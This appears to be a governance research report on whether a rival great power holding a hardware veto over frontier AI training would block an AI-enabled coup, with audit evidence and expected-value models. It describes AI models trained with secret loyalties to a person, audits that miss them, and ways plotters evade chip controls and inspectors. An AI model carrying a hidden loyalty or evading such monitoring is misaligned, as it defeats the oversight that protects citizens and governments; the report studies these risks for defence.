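# Would a Rival Great Power Block an AI-Enabled Power Grab in the Other Country?

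## The proposal: a rival state with a veto over frontier AI training

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would give the United States and China a degree of control over each other's largest AI projects. In the strongest versions, the specialised chips used to train new AI models would work only while the other country agreed. The designers of these schemes mostly wanted to stop either state from racing dangerously far ahead. The same mechanism might also let one country protect the other from its own leaders, by withholding the computation that an aspiring dictator needs.

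Suppose a US president plans to stay in office unlawfully, or the chief executive of an American AI company plans to take over the government. Either plan depends on training a new AI model more capable than anything the plotter's opponents have, and the chips needed to train it require a code from Beijing. Chinese officials could withhold the code, but would they? Nobody has ever held such a power, so we have to infer the answer from what those officials would know, what they would want and what the plotter could offer them. The same question arises if a faction in Beijing needs a code from Washington.

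### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. The plotter can be a leader, a military officer or a company executive. A leader who lawfully holds office and seizes powers the law denies him commits a self-coup. An attempt led by the heads of an AI company is a corporate seizure.

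Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the threat in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the arrival of very capable AI. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials removes this check.

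It could do so openly, through what the three authors call singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce that obeys one person or a small group. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. If nobody decides what the robots should do with an illegal order, they may carry it out. A war scare makes this more likely, because a military that fears falling behind will deploy the robots in a hurry.

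A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI model, to serve one person or group. The most likely plotter here is a company executive. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him and tells those systems to train the next generation of models to be loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until the army buys drones that will obey him. A 2025 paper described this as very hard to do unnoticed, because it still took a lot of technical work. That obstacle shrinks as AI takes over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when such research will be fully automated. He discusses this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview.

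Exclusive access to advanced AI could enable a power grab even if the army has bought no AI. A few executives or officials would keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could use it to design and build a private force quickly, or to break into whatever autonomous weapons the state already has. They might need to control only a small force, since past coups succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

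These routes reinforce one another. In a Forethought scenario set in 2030, the US government puts frontier AI development under a single director, Dr Reeves. He replaces his staff with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers, whose own AI is weaker, don't detect this. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

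The three authors recommend domestic remedies. Developers should audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties, and governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier. The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to power, and they value the ones that no one can remove alone. A foreign government's consent would be such a protection, because a president who can dismiss an inspector, or an executive who can mislead an auditor, cannot dismiss the government of China.

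### Why chips are the point of control

A training run is the large computation that produces a new AI model, and a frontier run is among the largest of its time. Inference is running a model after training, for instance to answer a question or steer a drone. Training and inference both need chips, but training concentrates an enormous amount of computation in one project.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a chip is a physical object that a government can keep from a user. Frontier projects are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Officials can measure how much computation these chips perform, and very few companies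 can make them.

Later estimates support the point that computing power is concentrated. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that ordinary devices are a poor substitute. Training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and the largest successful run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

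A keyholder is a party that must consent before certain AI chips will run a given computation. A great power has a rival's veto if it is the keyholder for the other's frontier training runs.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing chips has limits. Algorithms and hardware improve, so smaller clusters can do more each year, and some narrow models are dangerous even though they need little computation. The paper also lists concentration of power among the risks of governing chips. That risk bears directly on coups, because a plotter would want to control a system that can switch off data centres. This is an argument for dividing control of the system.

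### From shared votes to a US–China kill switch

Sastry and colleagues proposed multiparty control as one option for enforcement. Several parties would hold digital votes or vetoes over very large computations. The proposal was only a sketch, and the nineteen co-authors differed considerably on which of their options, if any, would be desirable.

A year later, Aarne and Petrie (2025) applied the idea to blocs of states in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They studied a processor that would sit on an AI chip, produce verifiable claims about its work and, if configured to, block forbidden computations. They worried that a state with a small lead in AI could use it to speed up its own AI research, widening the lead until the other side's nuclear and conventional deterrents no longer protected that side. A mutual veto is one of seven remedies they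 list, alongside caps on computing power and a shared international project. In the simple form, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding an operating licence. A narrower form, which they consider harder to implement, would cover only new kinds of training run that push the frontier, or large new deployments of existing models. They do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They see its value in bargaining, since the lagging side could press the leader to slow down or share technology.

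In a footnote on domestic politics, Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls the AI controls the country, so hardware guarantees could help to keep the armed forces under civilian command. They give foreign states no role in this. One of their precautions against abuse would remove the rival's veto, because a licence from any one of several major states would be enough to run a chip and no single state could stop it.

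The best-known version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026 and describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China register nearly all AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and make companies publish how they train their models. They put off superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that Beijing might sign such a deal because it is behind in the race and an enforced tie would suit it.

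The veto is there in case the deal collapses. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the US. If governments distrust the electronics, each country could instead build its new data centres abroad, for example the US in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland. Either method is much blunter than blocking one training run, because it removes whole data centres, and a country that uses it should expect the other to do the same. Kokotajlo considers this damage an advantage, since he does not want governments to destroy each other's computing power over a tariff.

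Plan A has no rule on whether a coup in one country would be a good enough reason for the other to use its veto. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, makes the wider complaint that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and that either side could resort to destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. One of the plan's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that research transparency plus the threat of destruction already improves on the status quo. The plan therefore neither forbids nor requires a country to stop a dictator from taking power in its rival.

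Plan A does try to prevent dictatorship, mostly by other means. Alexander fears that the present race will end with a government seizing the winning company or the company staging a coup against its government. To prevent this, the plan would spread comparable AI across many companies and several countries and make training methods public, so that secret loyalties would be hard to hide. When his interviewer asked whether full transparency would be enough against a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said it would not. He does link the kill switch to the problem at one point. If the deal broke down, a single company might reach superintelligence within a month without anyone else knowing, and destroying the newer data centres would slow it. Even then, the kill switch is a protection against the treaty collapsing. The designers of these vetoes did not set out to have a foreign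 power protect another country's constitution.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No state holds a veto over another's training runs. The nearest existing controls are unilateral. In January 2026, according to Alexander, the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to vet their customers much as banks do and to send chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. Those rules give Washington more information about buyers and more leverage over them, but they give Beijing no say in what American companies train.

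The two governments are at least talking about AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the official contacts from a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. After a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a new government dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that a first session had taken place within the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

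During Xi's state visit to the US that same week, the two sides went a little further, agreeing to hold another exchange in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council kept the ordinary term. The passages the two governments published are otherwise very similar, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and the incident channel (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

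A channel for reporting incidents falls far short of a veto over how the other side uses its chips. Some of the American interest in the talks is in gathering intelligence. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the meetings give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Sun, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers mutual transparency about strategic weapons difficult to achieve in the near term and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects. He and his colleague Xiao propose joint work on dangers including cyberattacks, biological misuse, terrorism and loss of control over AI systems, but neither lists a seizure of power inside either country. Plan A's creators put the chance of anything like their deal at between 5% and 20%.

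### Two doubts and a reply

Even if the veto existed, the rival might welcome turmoil, because a country whose institutions are fighting over who governs it is a weaker competitor. To let the turmoil continue, the rival would only have to keep sending the code as usual.

The rival might also strike a deal with the plotter, who needs its consent and, if he succeeds, will have a whole state's resources to offer in return. Kokotajlo worries about something similar, an oligarchy in which "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" reach an agreement. A commenter on the critique of Plan A argued more harshly that for any plan that spreads power, the parties in charge can agree on a similar plan that keeps the power for themselves.

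Despite both doubts, the rival might use its veto because it feared the winner. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country leading AI development could let its leaders take effective control of the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. A rival that believed this would have a selfish reason to refuse, whatever it thought of the other country's constitution. But Beijing might fear an elected American president with the same model nearly as much, and then it would want to refuse the training run with or without a coup.

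## What a training veto could stop, and what its holder would know

A rival can veto a computation only if the chips need its consent to run it, and the proposals differ on when they would. Aarne and Petrie go into the most detail. Their design gives governments two ways to control the security processor on an AI chip.

One form of veto is an operating licence, a digitally signed permission for a particular device. The chip stops working when the licence expires unless the issuer renews it. The issuer can refuse without citing a rule, so it can cut off a smuggler, a company it distrusts or, in principle, a president trying to make himself dictator.

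The other is a ruleset that applies equally to every user. The rules might, for example, block training above a certain size unless the model has passed safety tests. A few major states or blocs approve changes to the rules. Each holds a secret digital key, and the manufacturer builds the matching public keys into the processor. The processor accepts a change only if it carries the right signatures. In the basic version, every approver must sign.

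The rules also expire, after perhaps three months by the processor's own clock, and the chip then locks. Without an expiry date, an owner could escape a new restriction by never installing it. But the lock would let any approver shut down the world's AI data centres by refusing to sign anything, and so demand almost any concession in return for signing. A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could even use the lapse to disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules while negotiations continue.

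Aarne and Petrie also consider a softer default, in which an expired chip falls back on a restrictive "baseline ruleset" instead of locking. The ruleset would always allow small computations, and might also allow any workload the approvers had previously accepted, such as running a model they considered safe. They compare this to a bill of rights and expect it to be very hard to build at first.

### Whose signature counts

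Suppose a US president is planning a self-coup, and China is the only foreign government that might stop him. If a licence from any one major state is enough, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a protection against abuse, the president can license his own data centres because he controls US licensing, and China's refusal won't stop him. If every chip needs both an American and a Chinese licence, China can stop him by refusing its own.

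If every approver must sign rule changes, China can block a change but cannot stop a training run that the rules already allow. The president would need China's signature to lift an existing ban on the run. When the rules are about to expire, he can extend them himself if one signature is enough. He might do so secretly, agreeing to a new restriction in public while his own data centres continue under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that can prove which version of the rules they are running, and signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

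The number of approvers matters as well. If the US and China are the only two, a majority means both of them, and either can let the rules lapse. If there are three, any two can extend the rules over the objection of the other one. Any two can also refuse an extension, and Aarne and Petrie worry that they would use this to extort concessions from the third. In general, if there are *n* votes and a measure needs *k* of them, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.)

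| Signature rule | Can China alone stop a run that Washington wants? | What happens if China signs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A licence from any one major state is enough | No | The chips run on Washington's licence |
| Every chip needs both licences | Yes | The chips stop when the Chinese licence expires |
| Both must sign rule changes, but either can extend the old rules | Only if the run needs a rule change | The old rules continue |
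| Both must sign rule changes and extensions | Yes | The chips lock, or fall back on the baseline |
| Three approvers must all sign rule changes, but any two can extend the old rules | Only if the run needs a rule change | The old rules continue if the third approver agrees |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over rule changes, because without one, other states could write rules aimed at their chips or models. They even consider accepting the stronger veto that comes with expiry, under which AI development could continue only with every major power's consent. They think this would be more workable if the chips used for AI research were separate from those that run finished models, especially in critical systems.

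That separation would help narrow a veto on all computing power to one on frontier training runs. The broad veto is easier to build because the processor only has to check a licence. For the narrow one, engineers would have to define in advance, in terms a chip can check, what counts as a frontier training run, even though AI developers don't fully understand the technology themselves.

Even a clear right of refusal takes time to work. If licences last three months and China learns of a plot at a random moment, it will wait six weeks on average before the chips stop. Shorter licences would cut the wait, but every renewal is another chance for an unrelated quarrel to shut down data centres.

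### Plan A and the threat of destruction

Plan A relies on a much cruder deterrent. Each side could destroy the other's newer data centres, but could lose its own in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a less explosive variant of that idea.

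Tom Davidson examines the weak points of the threat in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under Plan A, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times faster. Davidson calculates that a burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take a couple of weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. By then, a foreign government that spent several days debating whether the other country's president was a usurper would be too late.

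Destroying a plotter's data centres might also fail to disarm him. Davidson warns that a government breaking the deal could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres, and could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", equal to what it held before the deal, and the threat of destruction would not cover this reserve. By Davidson's figures, the US would own 80% of the reserve and China 8%. In 2040, under Plan A, the US would have less than twice China's computing power (35% of the world total against 20%). If the two countries destroyed each other's newer data centres, an American plotter would lose most of his chips but still have ten times China's computing power.

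Davidson doubts that leaders would accept the economic damage, and one fix he suggests is letting AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. An automatic trigger could respond to a forbidden training run, but not to a president who ignored a court order, unless somebody had given it the authority to judge another country's politics.

Under Plan A, the only option short of destruction is bargaining. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. The critic objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with procedures, as the World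 Trade Organization's dispute system does. Governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing how the two sides would resolve disputes.

This gap is wider for a coup than for a corporate seizure. If an American company is planning to seize power, Beijing can warn the president, who has good reason to listen. If the president is the plotter, a warning to him would go to the suspect, which leaves Beijing to publish its evidence, keep quiet or destroy the data centres.

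### Three plots

A rival's refusal can stop a power grab only if the plot needs something the rival can withhold. A president could use models his country has already trained to watch his opponents, draft his orders and do the work of officials who resign. Refusing future training runs would take none of this away from him. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the files of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, so one government could hardly prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

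In late 2026 the leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. A plotter with access to a company's internal systems may therefore start with a large advantage over his opponents, and a veto that began tomorrow would not remove it. Plan A's near-term proposals include limiting the gap between internal and public models, which is one of only two parts of the plan that the critic singles out for praise.

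A broad veto would do more against this president because it also covers inference. One copy of a model needs few chips, but replacing thousands of officials takes many copies at once, and cutting off the large data centres would limit how many he could run. It would also cut off AI for everyone else in the country, including his opponents. It would not reach small clusters or any drones whose chips need no foreign licence. If the chips had a baseline ruleset, they might keep running approved models despite the veto.

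A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model during a training run that looked normal, and the rival holding the veto would approve it. Refusing the next run would not remove the loyalty from a model already in use in ministries and the army, and a baseline ruleset that permanently allowed approved models would protect it. The executive may not need a large run. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) produced secret loyalties by giving existing models some further training. A veto on frontier runs would not cover work on that scale.

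The veto becomes somewhat more useful if the executive needs each new generation of models to inherit the loyalty, as in Forethought's account of how such a plot would develop. The executive would then have to ask the keyholder to approve every large training run, and each request would be another chance to inspect the model, though this helps only if the inspectors can find the loyalty.

A training veto is best suited to stopping a military faction that needs a stronger model. Suppose some officers believe they could take over the rest of the army's autonomous weapons if they had a better hacking system than any that exists. To build it, they would need a new frontier training run, which requires a code from the rival country. The lawful government can also refuse if it still controls its own key, so the rival's refusal matters most when the faction has captured or deceived that government.

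Even then the refusal may only delay them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end. The officers might also get more out of an existing model by running it for longer on each problem, or have it do AI research, which could bring rapid progress without any large training run. Still, the officers' plot clearly depends on a future training run, while the president, who has existing models, does not need one and the executive may not.

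### What the keyholder can see

The keyholder has to recognise which run to refuse. Aarne and Petrie list what a chip could prove about a training run without giving away the model: how much computing power and data it used, how large the model is, how much of certain kinds of training it received, and how it scored on particular tests. A foreign official could use this data to distinguish a frontier run from routine work, but not to find out who will command the finished model.

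Aarne and Petrie concede that maliciousness "is not an intrinsic property of the computation itself". A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and a chip steering a drone could not easily detect whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. A trusted third party could supply the missing context, but it would then have a great deal of power over everyone who used the chips.

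Plan A would let the keyholder see much more. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find and inspect 98.5% of existing AI chips. Companies would keep a public, running log of their research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he prefers this to monthly inspections, because a company could misbehave between visits or persuade a small team of inspectors that dangerous work was harmless. He hopes the openness would also expose a president who secretly ordered AI systems to obey him in a constitutional crisis.

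However, the plan keeps customers' use of finished models out of public view, and a plotter would give his orders through those models. The critic of Plan A points out that the plan's monitoring equipment would still make it technically easy for governments to read most of this traffic. A foreign keyholder with that access might learn of a plot, but a would-be dictator could use it to read his opponents' plans.

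### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Audits of the model itself might supply information that chip data lack. Lamerton and Roger trained an open model, Qwen-2.5, at three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only with users who held extreme views and would help him by acting on them. With everyone else, the models behaved normally. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted another politician.

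Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, without examining their inner workings. When the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, they tried five techniques with 30 answers for each, and no answer from any model exposed the loyalty. (Zero out of 150 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.) Knowing what kind of user set off the behaviour did not help. When the auditors knew the politician's name, up to 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the technique. An auditor who knew the name and kept asking would eventually get a revealing answer, although Lamerton and Roger confirmed each one by hand and already knew what they were looking for.

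A foreign keyholder worried about a self-coup at least knows which name to try. In a corporate seizure the beneficiary might be any of several executives, founders or investors. Auditors could test every combination of beneficiary and trigger, but the work soon becomes unmanageable. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible triggers and 20 test conversations for each pair, they would need 100,000 conversations. (Only the 20 comes from Lamerton and Roger.)

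The results could also lead an auditor to suspect the wrong model. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest of the disloyal models showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, while the ordinary version of the same model, which had no secret loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that teach the loyalty into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5, another AI model, rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When harmful examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When they made up about 3%, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. These numbers are very small, and they concede that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare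 data that such a monitor would miss. The keyholder would also need to see the real training data. Plan A's openness would help with that, but a plotter would have strong reason to show inspectors different data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Across all 14 behaviours, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the most useful extra tool.

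The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then gone through the stronger form of training against confession. A competent plotter would avoid training on documents alone, because that makes the behaviour easier to detect.

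More recent work is more encouraging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a method that exposes a model's hidden behaviour by retraining a limited number of its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. The method worked on all seven of the AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result therefore provides little evidence about faint loyalties. An auditor would also need permission to retrain the model, and few American companies would give a Chinese inspector that access.

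### How much an alarm would prove

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse an innocent company. That rate matters as much to a keyholder as the detection rate, because nearly all training runs are innocent.

An example with invented numbers makes the problem clear. Suppose that one frontier run in 200 is part of a power grab. The keyholder's tests raise an alarm for 80% of those runs, and also for 5% of innocent ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 50 would belong to a plot, and 40 of those would set off an alarm. The other 9,950 would be innocent, but about 498 of them would set off an alarm too. That makes about 538 alarms, of which 40 are real. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

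P(plot | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.07

An alarm has about a 7% chance of being correct. A veto holder that refused after every alarm would block about twelve legitimate training runs for each illegitimate one, which would do both countries some harm.

Better detection would hardly help. If the tests caught every plot but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 7% to about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to about 45%. With the original tests, a second, fully independent alarm would raise it from 7% to 56%, but two tests that look for the same signs will tend to make the same mistakes.

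Ordinary intelligence could matter more than any of this. If diplomats and spies already thought there was a 10% chance that a particular run served a plot, the original alarm would raise it to 64%. A foreign government that understands the politics of the other capital can draw a much firmer conclusion from the same test than one that relies on the chips.

The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence. If the tests caught 58% of plots, matching the best overall rate in AuditBench, a run that set off no alarm would still have about a 1 in 450 chance of belonging to a plot. That is reassuring only if the original estimate of 1 in 200 was right.

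### Seizures that happen slowly

The example treats each run as a single event with a single alarm, but a leader can take power over several years. The critic of Plan A compares AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch. Each side knows when an attack has begun, and knows that the other side knows. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only warning came from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. The critic is discussing runaway AI development, but the comparison applies at least as well to a slow seizure of power.

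Each step in such a seizure can have a respectable explanation, as a commander-in-chief's request for obedient robots does. A president might also dismiss an inspector for incompetence, or buy all the army's AI from one company because it has the best product. Elected governments do such things without intending to end elections.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each step is twice as likely if the president is planning a self-coup as it is in ordinary politics, and that the steps are independent. The keyholder starts with odds of 1 to 199 that there is a plot, and each step doubles them. After seven steps the chance of a plot is 39%, and after the eighth it is 56%. A keyholder that refused only when a plot was more likely than not would approve every training run the president asked for during the first seven steps. The president might already have the model he needed by the time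 it refused.

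## The rival's choice as a calculation

Even if the keyholder has seen enough to believe that a plot is real, it still has to decide whether refusing the training run is worth the trouble. A simple model can show what that decision depends on. The model is original to this report and its numbers are invented, so it is useful mainly for seeing how the answer changes when they do.

Ellsberg (1960) used this method in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, to ask when Soviet leaders would prefer waiting to launching a nuclear attack. He gave each outcome a value, weighted it by the probability Soviet leaders would assign to it, and compared the totals for the two choices. He thought such a scheme was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

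| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Value to the rival if the other state's lawful order continues | 0 |
| T | Value to the rival of an attempt that fails and leaves chaos | 10 |
| G | Value to the rival of a new ruler who has consolidated power and has frontier AI | −60 |
| p | Chance that the power grab succeeds if the rival does not block it | 0.5 |
| e | Chance that a veto stops it | 0.6 |
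| c | Cost to the rival of using the veto | 8 |
| d | Value of the concessions the plotter offers | 50 |
| q | Chance that he honours them | 0.3 |

With these values, the rival would gain a little from turmoil in the other country and lose a lot if a dictator with frontier AI took power there.

If the rival allows the training run, it faces the new ruler with probability p and the chaos with probability 1 − p. The expected value is

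X = pG + (1 − p)T

If the plotter wins and keeps his word, the rival also gets the concessions, which adds pqd. Allowing the run is therefore worth X + pqd.

If the rival refuses, it pays c and gives up the concessions. With probability e the veto stops the plot, and the rival gets S. Otherwise the plot goes on as it would have, and the rival gets X. Refusing is therefore worth eS + (1 − e)X − c. The rival refuses when this is the larger total, and subtracting X from both sides gives

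e(S − X) > c + pqd

The left side is the rival's expected gain from protecting the other state's lawful order. The right side is the cost of the veto plus the bribe the rival gives up.

With the starting values, X is −25, so the left side is 0.6 × 25 = 15 and the right side is 8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 15.5. The right side is slightly larger, so the rival lets the power grab proceed.

### Five versions of the decision

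A 50% chance of success is realistic for an ordinary coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They left out self-coups, which succeed much more often. Political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed.

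If p rises to 0.9, X falls to −53, the expected gain from refusing rises to 31.8, and the expected loss rises only to 21.5, so the rival now blocks the run. It would also block the run at p = 0.8, where the gain is 27.6 and the loss is 20. But if p is 0.9 and the rival has a milder view of the winner, putting G at −20, the gain is only 10.2 and the loss is still 21.5, so it lets the self-coup proceed.

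| Case | p | G | e | c | Gain from refusing | Cost of refusing | Does the rival block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coup | 0.5 | −60 | 0.6 | 8 | 15 | 15.5 | No, narrowly |
| Self-coup | 0.9 | −60 | 0.6 | 8 | 31.8 | 21.5 | Yes |
| Self-coup, winner less feared | 0.9 | −20 | 0.6 | 8 | 10.2 | 21.5 | No |
| Self-coup, weak veto | 0.9 | −60 | 0.2 | 8 | 10.6 | 21.5 | No |
| Self-coup, expensive veto | 0.9 | −60 | 0.6 | 20 | 31.8 | 33.5 | No |

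The historical rates are only a rough guide to p. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is well short of consolidating it. Their data contain only 12 attempts in Europe, and Chin and Wright note that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies. But Chin and Wright also find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. A plotter with an AI workforce would depend less on those people, so his odds could be better than the historical rates.

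### Fear of the winner

The rival's view of the new ruler has the largest effect on its choice. In the self-coup case, the rival blocks only if it puts G below about −41. At −20, it would not block even if its veto were certain to work, because the gain would be 17 and the cost 21.5. If the plotter offered no bribe, the cost would be 8 and the rival would block.

But the rival's choice depends on how much worse the new ruler would be than the lawful government. If the rival also dreads an elected president with frontier AI and sets S at −50, its gain from refusing in the self-coup case falls from 31.8 to 1.8.

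*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which predicts that states will sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, gives a reason for such a low value. It argues that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival if its makers lose control of it, and also if they keep control of a powerful system. On that view, Beijing would have no particular reason to restore an elected president in place of a usurper.

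### A weak lever and a late one

The rival bears c whether or not the veto works, so it has less reason to use a weak veto. In the self-coup case, the rival blocks only if e, the veto's chance of stopping the plot, is at least 41%. If the president could rely on models his country had already trained, e would be well below that. Self-coups therefore have the odds that would most alarm a rival, but they are also the kind of plot that a training veto is least able to stop.

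How much the rival would lose by refusing matters in the same way. In the self-coup case, the rival would accept a loss of up to 18.3. Withholding approval for one training run might mean a smaller loss than that, but destroying data centres and losing its own in return, as under Plan A, could mean a far larger one.

The calculation also implies that the rival may decide to block the plotter too late. With the starting values, it allows the training run until p passes about 0.52, then blocks it. If p is below one in seven, it would rather let the attempt go ahead even if refusing had no downside and the plotter offered nothing, because it expects to gain from the failure. A plotter who looks weak may therefore get his training run. If the new AI model then makes him strong, the rival will want to block him, but vetoing training can no longer take the model away.

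So far the rival has been certain that there is a plot. If it is not, it pays c for nothing whenever the suspicion is false, and refusal is worthwhile only if the probability of a plot exceeds

c / (e(S − X) − pqd)

In the self-coup case this is 8/18.3, or about 44%. An alarm with a 7% chance of being correct would not come close, but the same alarm combined with good intelligence might.

If the plotter offers the rival nothing, the threshold drops to 25%, because the rival has no bribe to lose. But making an offer reveals the plot. In the self-coup case, a rival that is certain of the plot refuses the run despite the bribe, so a president whom Beijing only faintly suspects would do better to make no offer.

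### Deterring a plotter who is unsure

The plotter has to decide before he knows what the rival will do. Let W be what he gains by winning, L what he loses by failing, and r the chance, in his own estimation, that the rival refuses. His chance of success is then p(1 − re), and the attempt is worthwhile to him if

p(1 − re) > L / (W + L)

Suppose the president in the self-coup case (p = 0.9, e = 0.6) would lose three times as much by failing as he would gain by winning. He would need better than a 75% chance of success to go ahead. A 28% chance that the rival will refuse would put his odds below that, so a veto that would probably go unused can still deter him. If he stood to lose only as much as he could gain, he would go ahead unless he thought the chance of refusal was above 74%.

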